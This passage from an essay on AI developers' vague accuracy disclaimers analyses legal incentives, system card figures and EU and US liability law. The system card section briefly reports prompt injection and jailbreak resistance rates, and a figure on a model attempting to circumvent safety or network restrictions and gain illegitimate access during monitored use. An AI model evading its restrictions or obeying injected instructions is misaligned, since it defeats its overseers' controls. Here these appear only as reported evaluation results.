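The subjects these companies name are often ones that could lead to a lawsuit or regulatory action. Responses about people can be defamatory. Google also warns that an open source licence may cover code that Gemini generates. Anthropic forbids customers to rely on its services to trade securities, explaining that it is not a broker-dealer or registered investment adviser. None of these passages refers to a test in which the model did badly on the subject. This suggests that lawyers chose the subjects and that legal caution can make a warning more specific, which the hypothesis does not predict.

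| Product | Line on the screen | Date of consumer terms | Most specific wording in the terms or help page |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "can make mistakes. Check important info" | 1 January 2026 | No medical or other important decisions about a person |
| Claude | "can make mistakes. Please double-check responses" (2025) | 8 October 2025 | A detailed answer may still be wrong |
| Gemini | "can make mistakes, so double-check it" (2025) | Undated help page | Double-check responses about people |
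| Copilot | A reminder that it "can make mistakes" | 24 October 2025 | "for entertainment purposes only" |

### Copilot and the entertainment clause

The Copilot clause is the most extreme of the four disclaimers. Microsoft (2025) told users in its consumer terms that Copilot was for entertainment only and might not work as intended, and that they should not rely on it for important advice. Microsoft printed the warning in bold, but it attracted little attention for five months.

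In early April 2026, several technology sites noticed Microsoft's "entertainment only" disclaimer for Copilot. Android Authority guessed in *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026) that a lawyer had overcorrected. Others, including The Next Web in *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026), contrasted the disclaimer with Microsoft's advertising.

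That headline is a little unfair, because the $30 price was for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies buy for their staff and which Microsoft excluded from the consumer terms. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* explains that business customers had separate contracts without the entertainment clause. Microsoft therefore applied its bluntest disclaimer to consumers, the customers least able to negotiate.

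Microsoft responded that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing, and promised to change it in the next update. It also told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot was meant for all use cases. The explanation is incomplete because Microsoft kept the sentence in its October 2025 terms, which it said it had "rewritten and reorganized" to be clearer and simpler.

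It is less clear whether Microsoft kept its promise. A Microsoft (2026) summary of changes to its wider services agreement, effective 30 September, mentions a renamed Copilot section but not the entertainment wording. The Copilot terms are a separate document, so this omission doesn't settle the question.

Microsoft's clause calling a work tool entertainment is good evidence of legal caution, because it is hard to think of a commercial reason for it. But a disclaimer can become too embarrassing to keep. Microsoft promised to change this one because of ridicule in the press, though no court had ruled on it.

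Microsoft's fuller account of Copilot for individuals, a transparency note dated 10 November 2026, contains no error rate. Microsoft (2026) says that people often define performance as how often a system is correct, but that for Copilot it "must be defined more flexibly", because two users may disagree about how useful an answer is. That is reasonable for a poem, but it is not a good reason to withhold an error rate for drug doses, where a pharmacist can mark each answer right or wrong.

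The note also describes how Microsoft tests Copilot for "ungrounded content". People score the first results, and language models score later ones. The note doesn't include any of the scores. Microsoft may have left them out for an ordinary reason. Copilot runs on models from several developers and lets users choose between some of them, so a single rate could be misleading.

### The figures in system cards

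OpenAI publishes far more figures than its on-screen warning would suggest. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. The previous model resisted 96.23%, so the failure rate fell from about 3.8% to 0.2%. The card also includes confidence intervals for some tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

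Its figures on factual errors are harder to use. Astra's launch post reports a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

The precision of an error rate depends on the number of items tested. If OpenAI found 21 errors in 500 items, the true rate on such items could plausibly be between 2.8% and 6.3%. If it found 210 in 5,000, the range would shrink to between 3.7% and 4.8%. A reader who doesn't know the number of items cannot tell whether a later result of 6% would mean the model had become worse.

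The post also says that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across settings that control how long the model works on an answer. Forlini notes that the version most people use in ChatGPT may perform slightly differently. The hospital could be wrong to rely on a best-case figure.

Health scores are not error rates, though they look more relevant to the dose example. OpenAI's HealthBench awards points when an answer meets criteria that doctors wrote, such as advising a patient to seek urgent care. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1% on a related test, HealthBench Professional, according to OpenAI's launch post. That doesn't mean 42% of its answers were wrong, because an answer could give the correct dose and lose points for leaving out a side effect, or get the dose wrong and still collect most of the points.

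Anthropic gives a rate from real use for one kind of failure. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that attempts to get around safety or network restrictions, together with rarer attempts at illegitimate access, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored internally. The same passage is much vaguer about overconfidence, which would probably matter more to a user such as a nurse. It says Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

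A correct figure can also give the wrong impression. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly on a multilingual test of factual knowledge, the lowest share of the models compared. But it was "unsure" on another 55.2%. If the remaining 32.7% were right, 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. The 12.1% figure is useful for comparing models that decline at different rates, but someone who has received an answer needs the 27% figure to judge how likely it is to be wrong.

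Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro included a general warning about hallucinations and a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. As with Anthropic's test, the remaining 27.9% includes both wrong answers and questions the model declined to answer.

A nurse could not use any of these results to find out how often a model gets children's doses wrong. A hospital could use them to choose between models, because a model that invents fewer facts in general is probably also better on doses, but the hospital would still have to run its own test. Under OpenAI's standard business terms, customers are "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate enough for their use.

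A nurse is also unlikely to come across these figures. The PDF of the Astra card covers hallucinations on pages 19 and 20, and its assessment of the model's most dangerous capabilities does not begin until page 71. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, puts that assessment near the front, starting with biological, chemical and cyber risks. OpenAI seems to write mainly for readers who want to know whether a model is dangerous to the public. Known users of system cards include researchers, journalists and the lawyers suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's medical and mental health conversations.

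The law clearly does not stop developers from publishing error rates, but it may still encourage them to publish those rates in forms that are hard to turn into a promise about a particular task. A test result for a named model, with a caution that it does not represent ordinary use, is about as safe as a figure can be under contract or advertising law. A careful researcher would report the result the same way, so the form alone does not show why a developer chose it.

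### Two systematic studies

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and how they build and distribute them. Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues scored 13 companies in the 2025 edition, published that December. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Microsoft was not among the 13.

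The fall occurred partly because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Most of the indicators concern matters other than reliability, such as training data, computing power and how people use the models, so the index is only indirect evidence about error rates.

In it, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. All three are American companies under much the same law, so legal risk cannot explain most of the difference. A more likely explanation is that IBM sells to large businesses, which can ask for documentation before they buy. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for the top.

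The second study, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), more directly challenges the idea that fear of liability makes developers hedge more and more. The researchers put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, and asked those that accept images to interpret 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions. They searched the answers for medical disclaimers. Advice to see a doctor counted only if the answer also acknowledged that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice.

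| Task | Earlier share of answers with a disclaimer | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

Disclaimers were especially rare in answers about drug interactions and emergencies, where a wrong answer can do the most harm. Over the same period, people began suing over what chatbots told them, so disclaimers should have become more common if lawyers had controlled the wording of answers.

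The study covered only the models' answers, not fixed warnings under the chat box, so it does not show that developers stopped warning people altogether. Developers may have decided that one permanent line was enough, legally and otherwise, and that repeating it in every answer made the product worse. OpenAI treats some caveats as a fault. In the Astra card, it lists as an improvement that the model is less likely to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats".

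Product design explains the disappearance of disclaimers from medical answers more easily than legal strategy does. Those disclaimers were usually general, and they would have helped a lawyer defend against a failure-to-warn claim. The change does fit the hypothesis about legal incentives in one respect, because the disclaimers that disappeared were attached to the medical answers themselves, while a permanent general warning takes little effort and helped OpenAI in *Walters*.

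### Other reasons to be vague

Several explanations for vagueness have nothing to do with lawsuits. The simplest is that error rates vary so much by task that any single figure would be misleading. For example, no single error rate would help every user of a chatbot that answers questions about tax, football and chest pain. If this were the main reason, sellers of single-purpose systems would publish more figures, and Workado and Pieces did advertise accuracy rates for narrow products. But both rates were very flattering, so the sellers may have published them only because they were good news. Variation between tasks also doesn't explain why a developer would leave out the rate for a task it has already tested.

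Tests also go out of date quickly. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models did so well that the results no longer distinguished between them. It also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because the tests and scoring methods change. The Mythos Preview summary gives a similar warning about a test of whether models reject false premises, because Anthropic had made the test harder. These changes are a good reason not to put a permanent figure under a chat box, but a weaker reason to leave figures off a dated help page. OpenAI advertised a hallucination rate despite this problem, and the rate changed twice in two days.

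Competition may matter more. Developers publish their rivals' scores next to their own, and small changes can alter the comparison. On the day Astra launched, the mathematics score OpenAI listed for Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, and the next day it was 83%. A developer that volunteered a 32% error rate on children's doses could expect to see it in a competitor's sales presentation within a week. This explains why companies publish good results and hide bad ones. The model of the developer's choice also predicted this behavior from lost sales alone.

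Users who want a quick answer find repeated warnings irritating, and a company gains little by reminding them why they might leave. In a Recon Analytics survey cited by The Next Web, 44.2% of people who had stopped using Copilot gave distrust of its answers as their main reason. But dislike of warnings explains short warnings better than uninformative ones, since "Often wrong on children's doses" takes up no more space than "can make mistakes. Check important info".

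### How to tell these explanations apart

Comparing a company's terms across countries is one way to test the effect of law, because the company's legal position varies while its product stays much the same. In the United States, OpenAI supplies ChatGPT "as is" and caps its liability to individuals. Under its *Europe Terms of Use*, it promises consumers "reasonable skill and care" and applies the cap only to business use. The UK version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) recognises paying subscribers' right to a service that is fit for purpose and "as described".

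Yet each company's passages on accuracy are nearly identical in the two places. If legal risk closely controlled how developers describe reliability, those passages would probably have changed along with the disclaimers around them. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because one text is easier to maintain than two, and a lawyer has no reason to rewrite a vague sentence that is safe in both countries.

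By the end of 2023, a few months after Walters sued, OpenAI had dropped "people, places, or facts" from ChatGPT's on-screen warning. The change was more likely a designer's attempt to shorten the warning than a legal precaution. A lawyer worried about defamation would have wanted to keep the word "people", and OpenAI still uses the phrase in its terms.

The Munich judgment could provide a clearer test if it survives Google's appeal. Researchers could save the same AI Overviews in Germany and Austria before and after the final ruling and compare their warnings. If Google added more specific warnings only in Germany, the law would be the obvious explanation. If Google changed the warnings in neither country, or in every country at once, the result would be harder to interpret, because Google might apply one country's rule everywhere for convenience.

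If publishing honest reliability figures became legally safer, observers could tell which developers had withheld them for fear of lawsuits and which for fear of competitors. Those worried about lawsuits would start publishing, while those worried about competitors would wait until their competitors had to publish too.

A company's drafts and internal emails would be the most direct evidence. If a product team once proposed telling users that a chatbot was often wrong about drug doses, and someone replaced that with "can make mistakes", the emails would show who made the change and why. Discovery in the current lawsuits could uncover such emails, though probably not if they contain a lawyer's advice.

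## Rules that deny protection to vague statements

A warning that a chatbot "can make mistakes" helps its developer in court only if judges and juries give it some weight. In the model of the developer's choice, r is the chance of losing a lawsuit despite such a warning. Lawmakers can raise r by requiring courts to give such warnings less weight, and in Europe they have already done so for physical injuries.

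### Liability that a notice cannot exclude

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Even a careful manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by its defective products. A 1985 directive had the same basic rule, but lawyers disagreed about whether it applied to software. The new directive's definition of a product includes software.

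European Union directives open with recitals, which guide courts without binding them. The recitals in the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) give AI systems as an example of software, and treat software on the developer's servers the same as software on the customer's computer.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product (warnings are part of this), how people will foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. But under recital 31, warnings are not enough "to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a company cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

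A court would probably find the dose chatbot defective even with a warning that it "can make mistakes", because few people would expect a tool sold to hospitals to get a third of children's doses wrong. The developer would also struggle to blame a tired nurse for not checking, since foreseeable use includes misuse caused by a lack of concentration. Copilot's "entertainment purposes" clause would do little to protect Microsoft either, because anyone can foresee that people will use an office assistant for work.

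Article 15 prevents companies from limiting this liability by contract, so a cap of $100 would not bind an injured user.

The directive also makes a bad test result harder to hide. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile new documents from data it holds. A developer that has never calculated an error rate for children, for instance, might have to sort its logged complaints by the patient's age. If the developer refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective unless the developer proves otherwise. Claimants in many European countries have had much less access to company documents than Americans get through discovery.

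In the earlier model, punishing only developers that hid results discouraged testing. The directive largely avoids this problem because a developer's own ignorance is no defence. A developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but a simple test would have revealed the problem with children's doses.

National parliaments have to turn the directive into national law, and some are late. The German Bundestag passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) pointed out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government still had not introduced a bill in parliament. People generally can't sue a private company directly under an EU directive, so injured Austrians may have to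 rely on the old rules for a while.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data that people use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so Jake Moffatt could not have used it to recover the price of a flight, nor could the Munich publisher have used it against Google. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that lose their users' money.

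The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused harm through an AI system. It could have helped with some of the losses that the product rules exclude, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* had criticised the plan to cover defective AI and other AI harms in separate laws, because the boundary between them would be uncertain. Only one of the two laws is in force, so claimants whose harm it does not cover have to rely on national law. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the remaining gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist in the European Parliament.

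Recital 13 poses a harder problem because it excludes information from the definition of a product, giving e-books and media files as examples. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the right time was two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the mistake was in the advice, not in the physical newspaper.

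A developer could argue that a wrong dose is also just bad advice. The parents could reply that the newspaper only printed the columnist's words, while the chatbot produced the dose by running as designed. I think the parents have the better argument, since the recitals name AI systems and describe software as causing damage "through its execution". But no court has yet decided the question under the new directive, so developers can't be sure how much r has risen.

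### Unfair terms and "at your own risk"

Consumer law restricts disclaimers for a wider range of losses. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights that disadvantages the consumer. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, such as those excluding liability for a consumer's death or injury.

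Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Nor do consumers voluntarily accept a risk merely by agreeing to or knowing about a clause that tries to exclude this liability. If a developer's terms read "you use all answers at your own risk" and a wrong answer injured a British user, the user would still have to prove negligence, but the clause would not defeat the claim.

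EM Law (2026), a British law firm, explains that consumers also have a right to digital content that is of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, and that a contract cannot remove these rights. These rights mostly apply to paid content, so they do little for someone using a free chatbot.

The right to digital content "as described" could discourage developers from disclosing informative details. A published error rate can go out of date, and the developer could not use a disclaimer to escape a description it had given a consumer. This right therefore increases q, the risk of publishing a figure, and the ban on unfair exclusions increases r.

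Contracts between businesses leave more room for disclaimers. Under a 1977 Act, many exclusions must be reasonable, and EM Law advises that specific exclusions are more likely to be upheld than general ones. A clause stating that the supplier gives no warranty that outputs are "unique, complete or accurate" is specific in the legal sense, because it identifies the promise the supplier refuses to make, but it doesn't tell a nurse which doses to check. The firm also warns that a customer who acknowledges that some output will be inaccurate may be unable to sue over inaccurate output, so a general acknowledgement can still protect a supplier selling to businesses.

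Although these rules have existed for years, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for different countries contain near-identical passages on accuracy. This suggests that striking out a disclaimer does not by itself make a company more informative. Even a void clause can discourage legal claims, because most users will not know that a court would ignore it.

Developers may be able to rewrite a disclaimer as a description. The 1993 directive exempts plainly worded terms that define the main subject of the contract. "We are not liable for wrong answers" is an exclusion, but "this service produces draft text that may be inaccurate" looks more like a description of the product. A court could still treat the second term as an exclusion, though it would have to decide where description ends and exclusion begins.

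### Making specificity a condition of the defence

Lawmakers could instead let a developer rely on a warning only if it described the failure that caused the harm and appeared where the user would see it. "Can make mistakes" would then not protect a developer against a claim over a child's dose. "Often wrong on children's doses. Check every one." could protect the developer if it appeared beside the answer, but not if it appeared only in a system card.

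European contract law has a similar rule, though nobody seems to have proposed exactly this one for chatbots. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, digital services must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect. A supplier can depart from that standard only if it specifically informs the consumer that a particular characteristic falls short, and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. A permanent disclaimer under the text box would meet neither condition. The British Act has a looser exception, which covers defects that a trader specifically draws to the consumer's attention before the sale.

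The European exception is better designed than the ban on unfair terms to get developers to disclose problems, because a developer benefits from naming the problem. Its weakness is that it relies on the customer separately accepting the problem. People who click through terms of use without reading them will probably click through a box about children's doses too, and a nurse may never see what the hospital accepted.

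The Hangzhou court's requirement of conspicuous warnings at the appropriate time and place, when safety or property is at stake, covers the second half of the rule. Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* objects that developers can disclaim "anything and everything", and would require them to offer warranties and remedies consistent with principles such as accuracy, reliability and safety. Customers would then have a promise to enforce, and a developer would want to know how accurate its system was before making one. But the proposal does not specify how accurate a system must be. A developer might comply by warranting "reasonable accuracy", which would tell the nurse no more than the present warnings do.

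A specificity rule would have changed the argument in *Walters* more than the result. OpenAI could not have relied on its general warning, but it could still have relied on the messages telling Riehl that ChatGPT could not open the link. In the Winters case, OpenAI could not rely on its system card's passage on emotional overreliance, because users do not read system cards while asking about their symptoms.

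The rule would backfire if it covered only failures the developer knew about. A developer that had never tested children's doses would have nothing specific to disclose and could keep using its general warning. The rule should therefore also cover failures that reasonable testing would have revealed.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would bring several of these rules into federal law. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Only the first two would require proof of carelessness. The bill also covers financial and reputational harm, which the European directive leaves out.

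The bill defines an adequate warning as one that a reasonably prudent person would have given and that "communicates sufficient information on the reasonably foreseeable risks and safe use". A warning that a system "can make mistakes" contains almost no information about safe use. The claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.

Developers would not have to warn adults about risks that are open and obvious, so they could argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The Hamm court rejected a similar argument from the German clinic. The argument would be even weaker for the dose chatbot, since users could not guess that it did so much worse on children's doses.

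The bill would also ban terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. The ban would apply to contracts between developers and deployers, whereas the European directive protects only the injured person's claim. The developer of the dose chatbot could no longer be sure that a court would enforce a liability cap in its contract with the hospital.

But the bill would also make publishing figures riskier. Its definition of an express warranty includes any material "positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description". If a chatbot failed to match such a statement and someone was harmed as a result, the developer would be liable even if it had measured the error rate honestly and carefully. This liability might extend to a figure in a system card that the claimant had never read. If the bill raised q as much as r, the developer would stay as vague as before. The drafters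 could reduce this problem by specifying that a dated test result is not a promise about later performance.

The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier, and National Law Review notes that this may raise concerns about due process and fairness. Covering earlier harm would not improve disclosure, because a developer cannot go back and change a warning it displayed in 2024.

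The AI LEAD Act has made little progress. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as only introduced in late August 2026. It was not among the three serious bills on the most advanced AI that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December, all of which would create a regulator to evaluate models. Unless Congress passes the Act before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

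Some members of Congress are still interested in liability. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that much of Hawley's party and the White House disagree with his call for new rules.

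### Whether strict liability rewards candour

If a developer is liable for a wrong dose regardless of the warning it displayed, a specific warning may protect it no better in court than a vague one. Recital 31 makes no exception for specific warnings. Strict liability would then remove the legal incentive to be vague without creating one to be candid.

The directive still gives developers a small reward for clear warnings. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so a patient who ignored a clear warning beside an answer might recover less. This would not help the developer of the dose chatbot against the injured child, because the child did nothing wrong and a third party's mistake, such as the nurse's, does not reduce what the developer owes. But the developer could use the warning to argue, under national law, that the hospital should bear part of the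 cost.

Preventing accidents brings the larger reward. In the earlier model, publishing the 32% error rate cost the developer $2 million in cancelled orders, and losing a lawsuit cost it $60 million. The table uses the same amounts with invented probabilities.

| Rule | Chance of losing if vague | Chance of losing if it publishes | Expected damages saved by publishing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
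| General warnings help, and published figures are completely safe | 2% | 0% | $1.2 million | Stay vague |
| Strict liability, and nurses ignore the figure | 10% | 10% | None | Stay vague |
| Strict liability, and nurses catch more errors | 10% | 6% | $2.4 million | Publish |
| Only a specific warning is a defence | 5% | 1% | $2.4 million | Publish |

Under strict liability, publishing has to prevent more than a third of the lawsuits the developer would otherwise lose. That is a demanding condition, because warnings had only modest effects in the experiment with logic questions. A specificity rule depends less on how users behave, because the developer gets its defence by giving the warning. That is an advantage if the aim is disclosure, but a developer could warn nurses about children's doses, see them ignore the warning and keep its defence without fixing the chatbot. Strict liability is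 therefore the better rule for dangers that a developer can easily fix.

### Whether developers would withdraw useful services

Liability also affects how much of a risky activity people undertake, which Sarel treats separately from how carefully they do it. The developer of a free chatbot earns nothing extra when the chatbot sends someone to hospital in time, but may have to pay when it wrongly tells someone to stay at home. The developer's cheapest response is to have the chatbot refuse medical questions, which also deprives users of its good advice.

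Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagreed about liability in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act.

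The charger is a poor comparison for a medical chatbot. A charger's maker can remove the danger of explosion without removing anything useful, but a chatbot gives good and bad advice by the same process. Kokalari's reply does not settle the matter either, because the AI Act relies mainly on regulators for enforcement and does not give injured users a general right to compensation.

The objection is weaker for narrow products. Blocking questions about children would remove a fifth of the dose chatbot's test questions and four-fifths of its errors, and nurses could go back to looking those doses up. Strict liability also doesn't make a developer pay for every mistake, since the claimant still has to show that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect. A general chatbot is a harder case, because some of its users have no doctor to ask instead. By 9 December 2030, the European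 Commission must report on the directive's costs and benefits and on whether companies can get insurance.

### Whether specificity would bring back long lists

If a warning protects a company only when it names the failure that caused the harm, a cautious lawyer will want to name every possible failure. The same pressure lengthened drug labels. The European directive discourages this by giving a company no legal benefit for simply listing everything, but a rule that rewards specific warnings would seem to encourage it.

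Requiring a warning to appear when the user faces the danger it describes would help. A drug company prints the same leaflet for all patients, but a chatbot can hold back the warning about children's doses until someone asks about a child. The system would sometimes fail to recognize that a question was about a child, for example if a nurse typed a weight of 12 kilograms and no age. Even so, most nurses would see one relevant warning instead of a dozen irrelevant ones.

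Courts could also ask how often the chatbot is wrong when a warning appears. The long list imagined earlier would do badly on that test, because the answers it flagged were wrong barely more often than answers overall. A judge could reasonably reject the list as a defence and accept the warning about children alone, but only if the developer had run the test and kept the results.

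## Rules that require or protect published error rates

Lawmakers who want developers to publish error rates can require them to do so or protect those that publish voluntarily. A requirement can make developers disclose bad results, but someone has to decide which systems it covers and which tests count. Protection lowers a developer's chance of losing a lawsuit over a figure it publishes, and leaves the developer to decide whether to publish.

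### Accuracy levels under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to disclose accuracy in the instructions for use they give deployers. The current wording of *Article 13*, on the European Commission's website, requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy that the developer has tested and that "can be expected", the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. When appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for specific groups of people. *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy and also requires the systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of it.

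The dose chatbot's developer could not meet this duty by saying that the chatbot "can make mistakes", and probably not by giving only the overall error rate of 8%. Children are a specific group, and the developer knows that the chatbot is far less accurate for them. The Act comes closer to requiring the 32% figure for children than do the terms that Workado and Pieces accepted. But the instructions go to the hospital, and Article 13 does not require the figure to appear on the nurse's screen.

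The developer also has to do more than report a test result from a particular date, because the expected level of accuracy it must state is partly a forecast. A hospital could later complain that the forecast was wrong, and Articles 13 and 15 do not protect a developer who made it carefully.

Most chatbots fall outside these rules. A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one (Annex I). It is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications (Annex III). The developer largely sets that purpose through its instructions and marketing. A general assistant normally belongs to neither group, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. Its developer mainly has to let people know that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation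 of the transparency obligations* explain this and the other transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

This gives developers another reason to describe their products in general terms. OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT's output to make medical decisions about a person may also help keep ChatGPT out of the high-risk category.

The dose chatbot's developer could hardly claim a general purpose, and software that guides treatment often counts as a medical device in Europe. The developer would still have plenty of time to comply, because the EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. They were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

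### False statements under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about that risk (Mayer Brown, 2025).

The ban does not cover ordinary reliability. According to a guide by another law firm, FBT Gibbons, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, so wrong drug doses would not qualify however many children they harmed.

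SB 53's exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances" is the more useful part of the law for error rates. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the exception among legislators' changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is only partly right, because large developers have to publish something. But every voluntary remark adds some legal risk, and a vague remark adds less than a specific one. The exception reduces that risk for a developer that was honest and careful.

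SB 53's exception does not protect a developer that was honest but careless. If the same rule applied to error rates, OpenAI, which published health scores for Astra from tests with a faulty configuration, would have to show that its mistake was reasonable. The exception also limits only SB 53's own ban, so it would not stop a customer from suing under another law.

### Forecasts to investors

The US Congress has gone further in protecting companies' statements to investors. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 covers forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts, by companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A company is not liable in a private lawsuit over a forecast if it identifies the statement as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result different. It is also not liable if investors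 fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

Courts have interpreted "meaningful" to require specific warnings. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) quotes the congressional report on the Act, which states that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice". The paper also describes rulings that denied protection because the warnings were cursory or too cryptic for an average investor. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), an appeals court objected to warnings that stayed the same while the risks changed.

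Later cases are similar. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* describes a ruling that the database company MongoDB's warnings were specific enough because they explained what could reduce its customers' usage. The law firm adds that a company can get into trouble by not quantifying a risk when it should. Pillsbury's *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful?* advises that a warning about a "possible" risk does not protect a company that knows the risk is already occurring.

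"Can make mistakes" would almost certainly fail this test, although the judge in *Walters* counted ChatGPT's warnings in OpenAI's favour. But the standard is not strict. In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), an appeals court held that a company did not have to name the particular factor that eventually made its forecast wrong.

The Act can protect a listed company's forecast of an error rate, but not its report of a measured one. A company that tells investors "version 5 will be wrong on fewer than 1% of adult doses" is making a forecast and can claim protection. It cannot claim protection for reporting that version 4 was wrong on 2%, because that statement describes a past test.

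### What the 1995 Act changed

Research on the Act provides some of the best evidence that legal risk discourages specific statements. Nelson, an accounting professor, and Pritchard, a law professor, review earlier studies which found that American companies were significantly more likely to issue forecasts after the Act than before it. American companies also issued fewer forecasts, of both good and bad news, than companies in less litigious Canada. Companies that were sued immediately disclosed less. A lawyer would worry about a published error rate for the same reason as a forecast, although they are different kinds of statement.

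Nelson and Pritchard estimated how likely companies were to face a securities fraud class action. They then sampled 181 companies at high risk of such a suit and 112 at low risk, and compared the risk warnings in the companies' annual reports from 1996 to 2010. These warnings were voluntary until 2005, when the SEC began to require them from most public companies.

The researchers measured how long the warnings were, how easy they were to read, and how much of the text companies copied from the year before. To measure copying, they calculated the share of all three-word sequences in either year's text that appeared in both.

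Companies at high risk of a lawsuit wrote longer warnings, revised them more and used plainer language. Their median warning grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. At low-risk companies, the median never passed 600 words while warnings were voluntary. Once warnings became compulsory, that median rose sharply and the warnings became easier to read.

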